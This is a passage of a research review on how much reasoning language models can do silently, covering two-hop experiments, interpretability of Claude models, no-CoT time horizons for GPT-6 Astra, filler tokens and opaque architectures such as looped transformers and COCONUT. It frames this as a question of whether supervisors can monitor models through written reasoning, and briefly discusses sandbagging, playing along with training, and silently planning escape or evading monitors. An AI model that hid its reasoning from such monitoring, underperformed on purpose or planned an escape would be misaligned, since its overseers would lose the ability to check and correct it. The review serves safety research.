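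Biran and colleagues tested this explanation on questions that models got wrong despite knowing both facts. In LLaMA 3 8B, the intermediate name appeared at layer 12 in these cases, three layers later than when the model answered correctly. This timing is weak evidence, because in two of the six models the name appeared slightly earlier in the failures. In a better test, they copied a state from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the pass continue. For up to 66% of the failures, some choice of layers produced the right answer. That figure is inflated because a failure counted as repaired if any of the many choices worked, but the repairs show that some models had the information and had no suitable layers left to use it.

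The copied state gets a second trip through the lower layers, which is what a written token would have given it, and there is no word for a supervisor to read. (Looped transformers build a similar return trip into the design.)

### When two known facts don't combine

A model may also answer a two-step question because it has read the answer somewhere. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, ruled this out by inventing the facts. They taught four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, that Russ is married to Hay and, in separate documents, that Hay was born in a city called Showing. A question such as where Russ's spouse was born requires both facts. For 450 sets of facts, the training included these combined questions with their answers, so that the models could learn the skill. For another 243, it included only the facts. The models recalled the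 single facts and could usually combine them in writing, but did no better than chance without writing.

Facts being stored in the wrong order across layers cannot explain a failure this complete. If facts were scattered evenly through the layers, the first fact would be in a lower layer than the second about half the time, so accuracy should be around 50%. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama 3 8B by training the first facts into lower layers and the second facts into higher ones, but this made no difference.

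They suspect that the model's internal vector for "Hay" as an output differs from its vector for "Hay" as an input. Training on the first fact teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an output, and training on the second teaches it to use "Hay" as an input. When the model writes "Hay" out, the same word serves as both.

The same models sometimes succeeded when both facts had appeared in one training document or in the prompt. Llama 3 8B could also combine an invented fact with a real one. After learning that a fictional woman's favourite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes name the creator of her favourite language. It knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, so it knew both facts for close to 65% of the combined questions. It answered about 20% of the combined questions correctly, or roughly a third of those for which it knew both facts.

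That 20% still matters because no shortcut was available. The experiment also shows how easily a researcher could reach the wrong conclusion in either direction. Someone who saw only the first result might have announced that models can't reason silently over separate facts, and a supervisor might have relied on that claim. It would have turned out to be wrong, since GPT-6 Astra later made four or five inferences silently.

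### Texas, a rabbit and 36 + 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model. A model's raw units are hard to interpret because each one has many unrelated jobs. The researchers therefore trained a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million "features" that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They then mapped how these features influenced one another on a given prompt. Because the substitute only approximates the model, they treated each map as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the features in the real model.

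Researchers gave a language model the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered Sacramento. They also found a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model used both the two-step route and a memorised association in a single pass.

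In another test, the model completed a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" by writing "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, and they influenced its choice of the word "like". When the researchers inserted a different target word at the line break in 25 poems, the model ended the line with that word 70% of the time.

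Attention carries this plan from one token to the next as internal numbers, without lengthening the chain of serial steps. But someone reading the output would learn of the word "rabbit" only when the model wrote it.

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in fewer serial steps than a child, who adds 6 and 9, carries the 1, and then adds the tens. One set of the model's features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another used the last digits to calculate that it ended in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95. It had in effect memorised the addition table for single digits. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1. A written method, even one the model wrote, can therefore be a poor guide to how many steps the model takes internally.

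Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. They found planned rhymes in about half of the poems. The cases show that these mechanisms exist in one commercial model, but not how often it uses them. *How Transformers Solve Propositional Logic Problems* (2024) used interventions to identify circuits for solving logic problems in two open models, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The two models used surprisingly similar strategies.

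### A workspace of unspoken words

A model may have trouble reusing facts it has learned to produce, as Balesni and colleagues suspected. A shared internal format would help, because one part of the network could write a result that many other parts could read. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports that Claude models have such a format, consisting largely of concepts the models could put into words.

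Their method asks how a small change to the state at layer ℓ would alter the model's final states, at that position and at later ones. They average the answer over 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Here h_ℓ is the state after layer ℓ, h_final is the state after the last layer, and J_ℓ is a table of numbers that converts a change in h_ℓ into the resulting change in h_final. Multiplying a state by J_ℓ and scoring the result against the vocabulary gives a ranked list of words that the state tends to make the model write, now or later. Averaging J_ℓ over many prompts separates concepts the model could express from the words it is about to write.

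For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" reached the top of the list in the middle layers, though it appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the "spider" part of the state for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, swaps like this produced the answer that matched the new word in 70% of trials on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5.

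The researchers also exchanged the answers directly, to check whether the "spider" vector simply contains a little "8", in which case exchanging it would prove nothing about reasoning. Exchanging the intermediate concept took effect about 17% of the model's depth earlier than exchanging the answer, which fits a model that uses the concept of a spider before it has worked out the number.

The longest chain the researchers followed was arithmetic. Given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Opus 4.5 answered 49 at once. From earlier to later layers, the top entry in the list changed from 21 to 42 to 49. Sonnet 4.5 could also calculate while writing about something else. They told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the list showed "nine" and, some layers later, "seven".

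Removing the ten strongest of these concepts at each position, across a wide band of layers, cut accuracy on two-step questions to near zero, but the model could still classify text and recall simple facts. On school mathematics problems, the same removal hurt performance much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. This fits Korbak and colleagues' comparison of written reasoning to working memory, since the written steps seem to serve a function that the workspace otherwise would.

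A supervisor could in principle read the workspace as well as the text. Gurnee and colleagues think this would help, but they don't claim that every sophisticated plan must appear there. Well-practised behaviour can bypass the workspace. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the workspace while the model was reading a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue. Their method of reading the workspace also misses concepts that have no single-token name.

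Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's researchers studying Anthropic's models, though they did have outside critics. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe several rounds of exchanges with the team, which revised its report partly in response to their queries.

### Training written steps into the layers

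Models can learn to solve problems without writing out the steps, even if they first learned to solve them that way. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) showed this in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. They first trained a model to multiply by writing out its working, which for 12 × 34 means writing 48 and 360 before the answer. They then deleted the first token of the working from the training examples and trained the model further, repeating this until no working remained and the model answered directly.

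GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, learned in this way to multiply two nine-digit numbers with 99% accuracy. The working it had stopped writing was 246 tokens long. The same model trained directly on questions and answers scored 0%, and only 29% with four-digit numbers. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so no theorem had ruled out a shallow solution, and what the model had lacked was a way to find one. (It didn't quite do everything in one pass, because it wrote the answer of up to 18 digits one digit at a time, starting with the units.)

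With 11-digit numbers, the procedure let GPT-2 Small learn to do only some of the steps internally before its accuracy fell. On school mathematics problems, the larger Mistral 7B reached 51%, compared with 38% when trained to answer directly and 68% when it wrote out its steps. Phi-3 improved only from 28% to 31%.

Two years later, *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proved that a version of the procedure works on a simple task. The input is a list of 1s and −1s, and the answer is the product of k of them. The model has to discover which positions count. Training on answers alone needs an impractical number of examples. Written intermediate products make the task easy to learn, because the model can multiply pairs, then pairs of those results, and so on.

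With k = 16, there are 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 products to write. Huang and colleagues train the first layer with all 15 visible, then blank out the bottom eight and train a second layer, blank out the next four and train a third, and continue until only the answer is left. The four layers then compute what previously took 15 written steps. In general, log₂ k layers replace k − 1 written steps. The proof concerns a simplified transformer with an attention pattern made for the task, but it explains how written steps can help a model learn a silent method and can then be removed.

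Models can also learn to reason silently through very long training, without any written steps to remove. In experiments by Wang and colleagues in 2024, which Balesni and colleagues review, small transformers went through their training data 50 times and developed circuits for combining two facts. This is known as "grokking", in which a model starts to generalise long after it has memorised its examples. The circuits failed on combinations unlike those in training, and each example was only three tokens long, so it was unclear whether anything similar happened in real language models. The later work on Claude found two-step circuits in models trained on vast amounts of ordinary text.

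### What one serial step can hold

Folding changes the weights inside a model's layers so that it uses those layers better, but it doesn't add serial depth. GPT-2 Small had 12 layers both before and after it learned to multiply silently. A chain of products can become a tree, in which many multiplications run in parallel. A familiar chain can become a single lookup, as with Dallas and Austin. A model can also store a second copy of a fact in a higher layer, where it is still available if an earlier step finishes late. All of these changes use parameters, and large models have a great many.

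Redwood Research's measure of depth therefore cannot detect folding. Redwood's researchers also suggest that a shallow model might pick up skills, including some it could not have learned by itself, by training on the outputs of a much deeper model.

The limit on depth still applies to work that resists this kind of rearrangement. Nobody knows how to compute a million repeated squarings in a hundred layers, and a model can't look up the answer to a situation its training didn't prepare it for. Gurnee and colleagues also accept this limit.

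Their measurements allow a rough guess at how many unfamiliar steps fit in one pass. The workspace runs from about 38% to 92% of the way up the model, which is 54% of its depth. In the arithmetic example, 42 took the lead about 8% of the depth after 21 did. In the two-step questions, the answer came about 17% of the depth after the intermediate concept. If every step took between 8% and 17%, about three to seven would fit one after another. This estimate is crude because it applies a few averages from different models to the whole workspace, but it is in the same range as the four or five inferences that Astra seems to manage.

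By those figures, each inference in a 100-layer model would take 8 to 17 layers. Carlsmith supposed that deciding to play along with training takes ten steps, which would then not fit into one pass unless the model had already stored the conclusion.

The depth premise is therefore true, but depth limits how many learned operations can follow one another and sets no fixed limit on how much written reasoning each operation replaces. GPT-2 Small's 12 layers, helped only by the digits of the answer, replaced 246 tokens of written working, or about 20 tokens per layer. Equating one layer with one written step would have badly underestimated what the model could do without writing out its steps.

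## How much models solve without writing anything, and how fast that grows

Counting layers doesn't show how much reasoning a model can do silently, so researchers also test this directly. They give a model a problem, make it answer immediately, and check the answer. How well the model does is called its no-CoT (no chain-of-thought) performance. These tests are relevant to the difficulty premise because they show which tasks a model can solve without writing out its reasoning.

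Until September 2026, the best models seemed able to solve problems without writing anything only if those problems take a person two or three minutes. GPT-6 Astra then appeared to solve mathematics problems that take a person about half an hour, but it also failed at questions that a well-informed person could answer in under two minutes.

### Making a model answer at once

Reasoning models normally write before they answer, so testers have to keep them from writing. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reruns the tests from an earlier paper, *Think Fast*, on Astra. It instructs the model to give its answer in the first token, without planning, checking or reconsidering.

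Instructing a model to answer without writing out its reasoning proves little on its own, because OpenAI's models can reason in text that users never see. But OpenAI's API reports how many of these reasoning tokens each reply used, and Astra used essentially none. In a follow-up experiment, the count was zero for all 71,000 replies. This check depends on OpenAI's count being accurate. Subramani, who used the same check in his tests, also pointed out that Astra got some of his hardest questions wrong, which would be odd if it had been reasoning in hidden text.

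A model can also work through a problem inside its answer. When writing a program, for example, it can work something out in the third line and use it in the tenth. So 31 of the 37 benchmarks (sets of test questions) ask for a one-token answer, and the researchers calculate results both with and without the other six. OpenAI makes the same distinction in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). It found that Astra could do far more without a chain of thought than earlier models, even on tasks that require an immediate number and leave no room for working in the answer.

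The scores are probably lower bounds on what a model could do without writing. GPT-2 Small couldn't multiply nine-digit numbers this way until researchers trained it to, and these tests involve no such training. A model could also underperform on purpose. But the researchers who ran the tests gave Astra a new instruction that helped it answer without written reasoning, so the scores may slightly overstate its lead over earlier models, though the researchers doubt the effect is large.

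### From scores to minutes

A score of 77% means little unless we know how hard the questions were. Researchers therefore convert scores into a no-CoT time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of solving without a chain of thought.

They first estimate how long each question takes a person. They then correct the scores for guessing. On questions with four options, for example, a model that guesses gets 25% right, so a score of 62.5% counts as 50%. Finally, they fit a curve that falls as tasks get longer:

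p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ˢ)

Here p(t) is the model's chance of solving a task that takes a person t minutes, and s measures how steeply the curve falls. The horizon, h, is the task length at which that chance is one half. Every benchmark gets equal weight, so one with 5,250 questions counts no more than one with 48. To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers repeat the fit thousands of times on random resamples of the data and allow for errors in the human times.

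This method gives GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a 95% range from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. Astra's horizon is 2.5 hours on the 31 benchmarks with one-token answers, with a range from 13 minutes to far beyond the longest task tested.

The estimate is so uncertain because Astra's success hardly depends on how long a task takes people. It scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, and many of its failures were on short puzzles. The fitted s is only 0.276, so doubling the length of a task lowers the odds of success by about 17%. With a curve this flat, small changes in the data can shift the 50% point by hours.

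### Ten benchmarks that do not exist

The researchers thought 2.5 hours was too high because there were too few long tasks. To correct for this, they added ten imaginary benchmarks, whose tasks would take people 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would score zero on all of them. They chose ten to balance the ten that Astra had nearly mastered. The horizon fell to 18.7 minutes, with a range of about 8 minutes to an hour.

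They also left out the benchmarks on which Astra's scores barely varied, most of which it had nearly mastered. This gave a horizon of 9.2 minutes, which they consider too low because it discards Astra's best results. They guess that the horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes.

The estimate depends heavily on which imaginary benchmarks are added. Adding one with 32-hour tasks gives a median of 1.6 hours, while adding twenty, with task lengths starting at one hour, gives 13 minutes. Adding three, with tasks of 4, 8 and 16 hours, gives a median of 43 minutes, but the range extends from 10 minutes to about 5 hours.

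The researchers defend the zeros by pointing out that Astra already does badly on some short puzzles, and that it would be surprising if a model could do 32 hours of human work without writing anything. One commenter replied that this doesn't justify a zero at two hours. Based on the published data, the commenter would not have been surprised if Astra had solved 60% of tasks lasting two to four hours. They preferred to say that Astra has no well-defined horizon, and that if it had one, it would probably be above 8 minutes.

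The fitted curves support this objection. The original curve predicts that Astra would solve about 52% of two-hour tasks and 27% of 96-hour tasks, so every added zero contradicts it. After the researchers add the zeros and refit the curve, it still predicts 26% at two hours. The 19-minute figure is therefore a compromise between real scores on short tasks and imaginary scores on long ones, and it describes neither well. The researchers agree that only real benchmarks with longer tasks can settle the question.

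The 80% horizon, the length of task that Astra solves four times out of five, is much less sensitive to these choices because it depends largely on the results on short tasks. It is 60 seconds without the imaginary benchmarks and 90 seconds with them, so Astra works reliably without writing only on tasks that take a person a minute or so. That may not reassure a supervisor much, because an agent on a long job gets a new chance to notice an opportunity at every token and may need to succeed only once. But these separate attempts don't form one longer chain of reasoning unless the text carries the result of one attempt to the next.

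The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used only competition mathematics to avoid mixing different kinds of tasks. In results OpenAI published alongside Astra, the institute estimated the model's horizon at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute had little time for testing and warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems during training, which would inflate the estimate.

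*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a median estimate of 24 minutes for competition mathematics alone, with a range of 17 to 41 minutes. The two results agree well, but both could be too high if Astra had seen the problems before.

### An uneven set of skills

Comparing scores on the same benchmarks doesn't require fitting a curve. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37, and its average score was 19.5 percentage points higher. The improvement varied greatly between benchmarks. The table shows some of the scores, with a median estimate of Astra's horizon where the researchers could make a usable one.

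| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% | 24 minutes |
| ARC-AGI-1, puzzles about patterns in coloured grids | 28% | 92% | No usable estimate |
| Following a chain of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% | No usable estimate |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Tower of London, a puzzle that psychologists use to test planning | 37% | 70% | 17 seconds |
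| Crosswords | 14% | 24% | 28 seconds |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| KenKen, a number puzzle similar to sudoku | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

Astra's horizon is almost a hundred times longer for competition mathematics than for KenKen, so a single horizon for the whole model leaves out most of what the tests found. Its sudoku score rose by only six points, which fits the earlier point that each blank in a hard sudoku depends on others. But chess puzzles also require looking ahead, and its score on those more than doubled.

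The median of Astra's usable horizons leaves out many of its largest improvements, because the benchmarks it has nearly mastered have no usable horizon. The analysis puts this median at around 2 to 3 minutes, although the listed values give about 4, and suggests comparing it with GPT-5.5's 3.0 minutes. That comparison would misleadingly make it look as though almost nothing had changed.

### Questions with several links

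Multi-hop questions, in which each fact leads to the next, come closer to counting inferences, but only if the model can't skip the links. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "United States" without working out the year, because it has seen her name and the country in the same text or because the answer is so common. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data. Balesni and colleagues set a stricter test by using invented facts.

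Subramani instead wrote 24 unusual prompts, most of them long chains of facts that nobody was likely to have put together before. He ran each prompt at least 20 times on Astra and on GPT-5.6 Sol, for 540 replies per model, and the reasoning token count was always zero. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt.

One set of questions shows Astra's limit. The model has to identify a capital city's airport, count the letters in the surname of the inventor the airport is named after, and name the chemical element with that atomic number. The easiest version names the city, while in the others the model has to work it out from clues. The table counts each link as one inference, which is only approximate.

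| Starting point | Inferences | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The capital farthest down the Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| The same, but with Ulm given as Einstein's birthplace | 6 | 20% | 0% |

In the last row, adding Einstein's birthplace to the chain cut Astra's accuracy from 62% to 20%. Because the birthplace is an easy fact, the drop suggests that Astra was running out of capacity for another step, not that it didn't know the fact.

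Subramani concluded that Astra can manage about four or five inferences when at least one requires a fairly rare fact, and that Sol can manage two or three. He also asked both models to decode a secret message from a worked example, and neither ever succeeded. He did not claim to be systematic. Running one question 50 times shows how reliably a model answers that question, but not how it would do on others of the same length.

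Sol's two or three inferences also matter because, if Subramani's guess about simple sandbagging is right, a model could probably do it without writing anything before Astra existed.

### Numbers that contain no reasoning

Filler tokens, such as the row of dots described earlier, give a model room to do more computation in parallel, but for years models seemed unable to use them. In Redwood Research's *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, models had to write something like "a b c d e" before solving a mathematics problem. GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 did no better with the extra letters. Lanham had earlier found the same with Claude.

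*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) warned against assuming that the failures would last. They might reflect a basic limit of transformers or a difficulty in training them, but larger models might still succeed.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that Astra did better on competition mathematics when each question was followed by the numbers from 1 to N, though it still had to answer at once. Accuracy rose by 2 percentage points with ten numbers and by 9.5 with 100. With 500 it rose by 12.4 points, from 77.1% to about 89.5%, which removed more than half of Astra's errors. Going on to 1,000 brought no further improvement.

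The researchers also added a sentence about the filler to the instructions, but that sentence was already there when ten numbers of filler helped only slightly, so most of the gain must come from the extra positions. Astra therefore often fails on these problems because it lacks room for parallel work, even though it has enough layers for the sequential steps.

Filler helped less on other tasks, raising accuracy by at most about 4 points on a set of difficult science questions and 4.5 on a task called Hash. On a test about strategic scheming with numerical answers, ten filler numbers lowered accuracy by 14 points, and the researchers give no explanation.

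The mathematics result means that a supervisor can't judge how much reasoning a model did in readable text by counting the tokens before its answer. Adding 500 numbers to the prompt made the model much better at mathematics, though the numbers contained none of its reasoning. Because the experiment supplied the numbers, it doesn't show that Astra would choose to write such filler itself.

### Why thirty minutes is not thirty minutes of steps

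A 30-minute horizon means that the model solves half of the problems that take a person 30 minutes. It doesn't measure how long the model thinks silently, and the model may reach the answer in a completely different way than a person would.

Roger roughly estimates, from a comparison with neurons, that a brain can perform 1.8 million serial operations in half an hour, while a 100-layer transformer performs about 400 in one pass. Astra may perform several times as many as that transformer, but it can't perform millions with a depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's. It must therefore reach its answers in far fewer serial operations than a person can perform in half an hour.

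It can do so partly because people are slow at things that transformers do in parallel. A contestant in a mathematics competition may spend 20 minutes trying one approach after another, while a model could test several at once or recognise the type of problem immediately. The ten lookups that Astra follows perfectly may also take fewer than ten steps. If the prompt lists all the links, the model can repeatedly join them in pairs, as helpers could with the clues of the treasure hunt, and reach the end of the chain in four rounds.

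Subramani thinks a person who knows the facts could take less than two minutes to answer the multi-hop questions that Astra gets wrong. These questions are hard for Astra because it has to look up each fact before it knows which one to look up next. A model can therefore have a half-hour horizon in mathematics and still fail at simple reasoning that would take a person two minutes.

Readers of the Astra estimates disagreed about what these time horizons mean for safety. One argued that four minutes is plenty of time for a person to wonder whether to escape and to think of harmless-looking ways to explore the possibility. Another thought that even an hour is too short for real long-term planning or for evading good monitors, at least if AI companies are moderately competent. Both assume that a horizon measured on mathematics also applies to planning. Astra's horizon of 17 seconds on the Tower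 of London is a reason to doubt this, though moving pieces in a puzzle is a poor test of planning an escape. The number of dependent inferences a task requires seems a better guide than time. By that measure the first reader's scenario is plausible, because wondering whether to escape takes few such inferences.

### Forecasts that Astra overtook

Before Astra, the no-CoT horizon of the best models doubled about once a year. *Think Fast* used data from 2019 to April 2026 to forecast that the horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. If the current estimates are roughly right, Astra reached 30 minutes about four years earlier than forecast.

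The increase in a single generation is large by either measurement. UK AISI's figures rose 8.6-fold between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, which is about three doublings, or three years of growth at the old rate. The increase from GPT-5.5's 3.0 minutes to the adjusted figure of 18.7 minutes is about sixfold.

The first problem in extending this to 2030 is choosing a starting point. If Astra's horizon is 19 minutes and doubles every year, models would reach about 5 hours by September 2030. Starting from 9.2 minutes, they would reach about 2.5 hours, and starting from the raw estimate of 2.5 hours, they would reach 40 hours. The gap between the lowest and highest estimates of Astra's current horizon equals about four years of growth at the old rate.

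The second problem is that nobody knows whether the old rate still applies, because one model isn't enough to tell whether progress has sped up or made a single large jump. If Astra's looped design produced the jump, for example, the next model with that design might improve only at the usual pace. One reader worried that models might reach a couple of hours within a year. Another sixfold jump would take them there, from 19 minutes to nearly two hours.

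Forecasts of what models can do *with* written reasoning have also needed quick revision. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that trend too.

Compared with the silent results, this trend gave some support to people who expected hard reasoning to stay in text. A horizon that doubles every 4.7 months grows almost sixfold in a year, while the silent horizon only doubled. The two series use different kinds of task, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the ratio between what models could do with and without writing was roughly tripling each year. If so, a growing share of their most advanced work would have required a chain of thought. Astra's jump interrupts that pattern, and a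 few more jumps like it would reverse it.

A second model with a measured horizon would help distinguish a single jump from a new trend. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, to its system card on 22 September 2026, but the published monitoring results for that model don't include a no-CoT horizon.

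## Architectures that carry reasoning forward without words

If Astra is a looped transformer, as a news report claimed, its jump in silent performance may come partly from a design that takes more steps between words. Looping is one of several alternatives to written tokens, which the text premise holds are the only competitive way to carry reasoning from one pass to the next. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) aims to remove the bottleneck behind this premise, which is that a late result in a standard transformer can reach an earlier layer only as an output token. Researchers have already built models without this bottleneck, but the questions of how much hidden depth each design adds and whether it can compete with writing remain.

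### Going through the same layers again

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped transformer with 3.5 billion parameters. Its first two layers process the input. A block of four layers then combines the processed input with a state, initially random numbers, to produce a new state, which goes back into the same block. After the last loop, two final layers turn the state into a prediction. With 32 loops, the model's eight layers have an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers.

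During training, the researchers chose the number of loops at random, usually below the average but occasionally far above it. The finished model therefore works with different numbers of loops, and whoever runs it can choose how many.

By Redwood Research's count, looping a whole forward pass k times multiplies the opaque serial depth by k. The depth is still limited, because the model has to emit a token after the last loop and only that token feeds back into the first layer.

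One variation removes the ceiling on depth by letting loops share the keys and values that attention stores for later tokens. Normally, the first loop at token 51 reads what the first loop at token 50 stored. If the loops share one store to save memory, the first loop at token 51 may instead read what token 50 computed in its last loop. A late result then reaches an early layer without becoming a word, and the depth can grow with every token. Geiping and colleagues propose this kind of sharing, and the developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small looped model, also tried it. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, reports that it halved the memory needed but made the model worse, so the developers released a version with separate stores.

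### Feeding the last state back as input

COCONUT, a method that Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta proposed in 2024, feeds the model's final state directly back into layer 1 instead of using it to choose a token. In the earlier example of 17 × 24, the 340 would return to layer 1 as a list of numbers that nobody can read, and all 100 layers could then use it.

Each such step adds the depth of a full pass, so 1,000 steps would increase the 100-layer example model's depth from 9,300 gates to 9.3 million. Training also sends corrections backward through these states, which is enough for them to count as unreadable under Redwood Research's rule.

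A narrow channel can be just as opaque. In abstract chain of thought, which Ramji and colleagues proposed in 2026, the model still writes one token at a time, but it can use new symbols that have no meaning in human text. Redwood Research multiplies the depth by the number of steps here too.

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, kept ordinary words and added a second channel beside them. The input to the next pass is

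(W_H h) ⊙ σ(W_G e),

where h is the previous token's final state, e is the vector for the token the model has just written, and W_H and W_G are tables of learned weights. The function σ squeezes each number to between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The state supplies the content, and the word controls how much of each entry gets through. This adds less than 1% to the computation for each token.

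Wang and colleagues say that their design, the full-bandwidth transformer, does not increase the order of magnitude of the serial depth, while Redwood Research counts it among the designs that greatly increase opaque depth. Both are right, because serial depth counts the whole chain of computation and opaque depth counts only the longest stretch that doesn't pass through a word. A 100-layer model that writes 4,000 tokens has a chain of up to 400,000 layer-steps with or without the second channel. In an ordinary model, the chain has to pass through a word every 100 steps, but in a full-bandwidth transformer it can run from beginning to end through the internal states.

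The trained model seems to use little of that capacity. Wang and colleagues took four answers to mathematics problems, averaging 420 tokens, and recomputed the model's internal states by running each finished text through it three times, with all tokens processed in parallel rather than one by one. In three passes, the new channel can carry a result forward by only two tokens. The recomputed states still gave the same most likely next token at 99.88% of positions, so longer hidden chains can hardly have mattered for these answers once the words were known. Training used at most three passes, which gave the model little reason to build such chains. A model trained to use the channel over hundreds of tokens might behave differently.

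*Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) opens the channel further by letting each part of a layer draw on several of the previous token's deeper states.

### Running states that remain shallow

Kimi-K3 and other hybrid models carry a running state along the text, as older recurrent networks did, but each update is simple enough to keep the depth low. In the simplest case, the state s changes at token t by

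sₜ = aₜsₜ₋₁ + bₜ,

where aₜ and bₜ come from the layer's input at that token. Two updates in a row amount to a single update of the same form:

s₂ = (a₂a₁)s₀ + (a₂b₁ + b₂).

A computer can therefore combine neighbouring updates in a tree, as the helpers did with the rearrangements of cups. Mamba, an influential design of this type, usually runs token by token, but a shallow parallel calculation gives the same result. For this reason, Redwood Research finds only a moderate increase in depth, though the increase is somewhat larger for layers like Kimi-K3's. COCONUT and full-bandwidth transformers pass their states through the whole stack of layers at each token, and there is no known general way to merge those steps.

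The same shortcut lets developers train these layers on all positions at once. That fits Merrill and Sabharwal's suspicion that any design as parallel as the transformer will have a similar limit.

### Revising a whole passage at once

Text diffusion models draft a whole passage and then revise it repeatedly. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, begins with 256 random tokens. At each step, it predicts a token for every position, attending to all the tokens before and after it. It keeps the predictions that have fairly high confidence and replaces the others with random tokens.

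For each position, the model also passes to the next step an average of the vectors for all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "cat" a 60% chance and "dog" 40%, it passes on 0.6 times the vector for "cat" plus 0.4 times the vector for "dog", while the draft can show only one of the two words.

In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the depth with the program released by Brown-Cohen and colleagues. The bound is 608,016 if people can't read what passes between steps and 23,571 if they can. These are 28.6 and 1.1 times the bound for the corresponding ordinary Gemma 4 model, which is 21,235. The larger figure assumes 48 steps, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make the depth about a third as large.

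To find out which reading is more accurate, the researchers removed most of the information from the vectors, keeping only the eight most likely tokens at each position or only those with a probability above 3%. The model did as well as before on tests of programming, mathematics and science. The tokens above the threshold were mostly the word that finally appeared at that position or a nearby one, or a word with a similar meaning. When the researchers always kept eight, many made no sense, because the model was often sure of one word and the other seven were arbitrary.

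The lower figure therefore seems to describe this model better. People may still be unable to follow the reasoning, since every token can change at every step and later words can influence earlier ones. Engels and colleagues also warn that their result depends on a design that keeps the vectors close to those of real words, and that heavy reinforcement learning on outcomes could make the vectors less readable. Redwood Research still classes DiffusionGemma as deep, because its rule is meant for use before training and so can't rely on what people later manage to decode. It doesn't class diffusion models as deep if they pass on only text, though it expects their drafts to be harder to follow than an ordinary chain of thought.

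The table compares each design with one pass of a similar ordinary transformer.

| Design | What carries reasoning forward | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | Written tokens | 1 |
| Looped transformer | The state, sent back through the layers before each token | The number of loops, if the whole pass repeats |
| Mamba and similar layers | A running state with simple updates | Moderately above 1 |
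| COCONUT | The final state, in place of a token | The number of silent steps |
| Full-bandwidth transformer | The final state, alongside each token | Up to the number of tokens |
| DiffusionGemma | A draft and a vector for each position | 28.6 or 1.1, depending on whether people can read the vectors |

### What extra depth costs and earns

The main obstacle to the deepest designs is that they prevent parallel training. A model that needs the previous token's final state would have to process every training text one token at a time, like a recurrent network.

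Wang and colleagues avoid most of this extra work with an approximation. They start with an ordinary pass over the training text. A second pass gives each position the final state that the first pass computed for the position before it, and a third repeats this with the updated states. In one schedule, 75% of the training batches had one pass, 22% had two and 3% had three, an average of 1.28 passes. The feedback remained stable for 1,000 passes when training included the three-pass batches, but without them it became unstable when it ran for longer than in training. The researchers don't know exactly why the states settle after only three passes.

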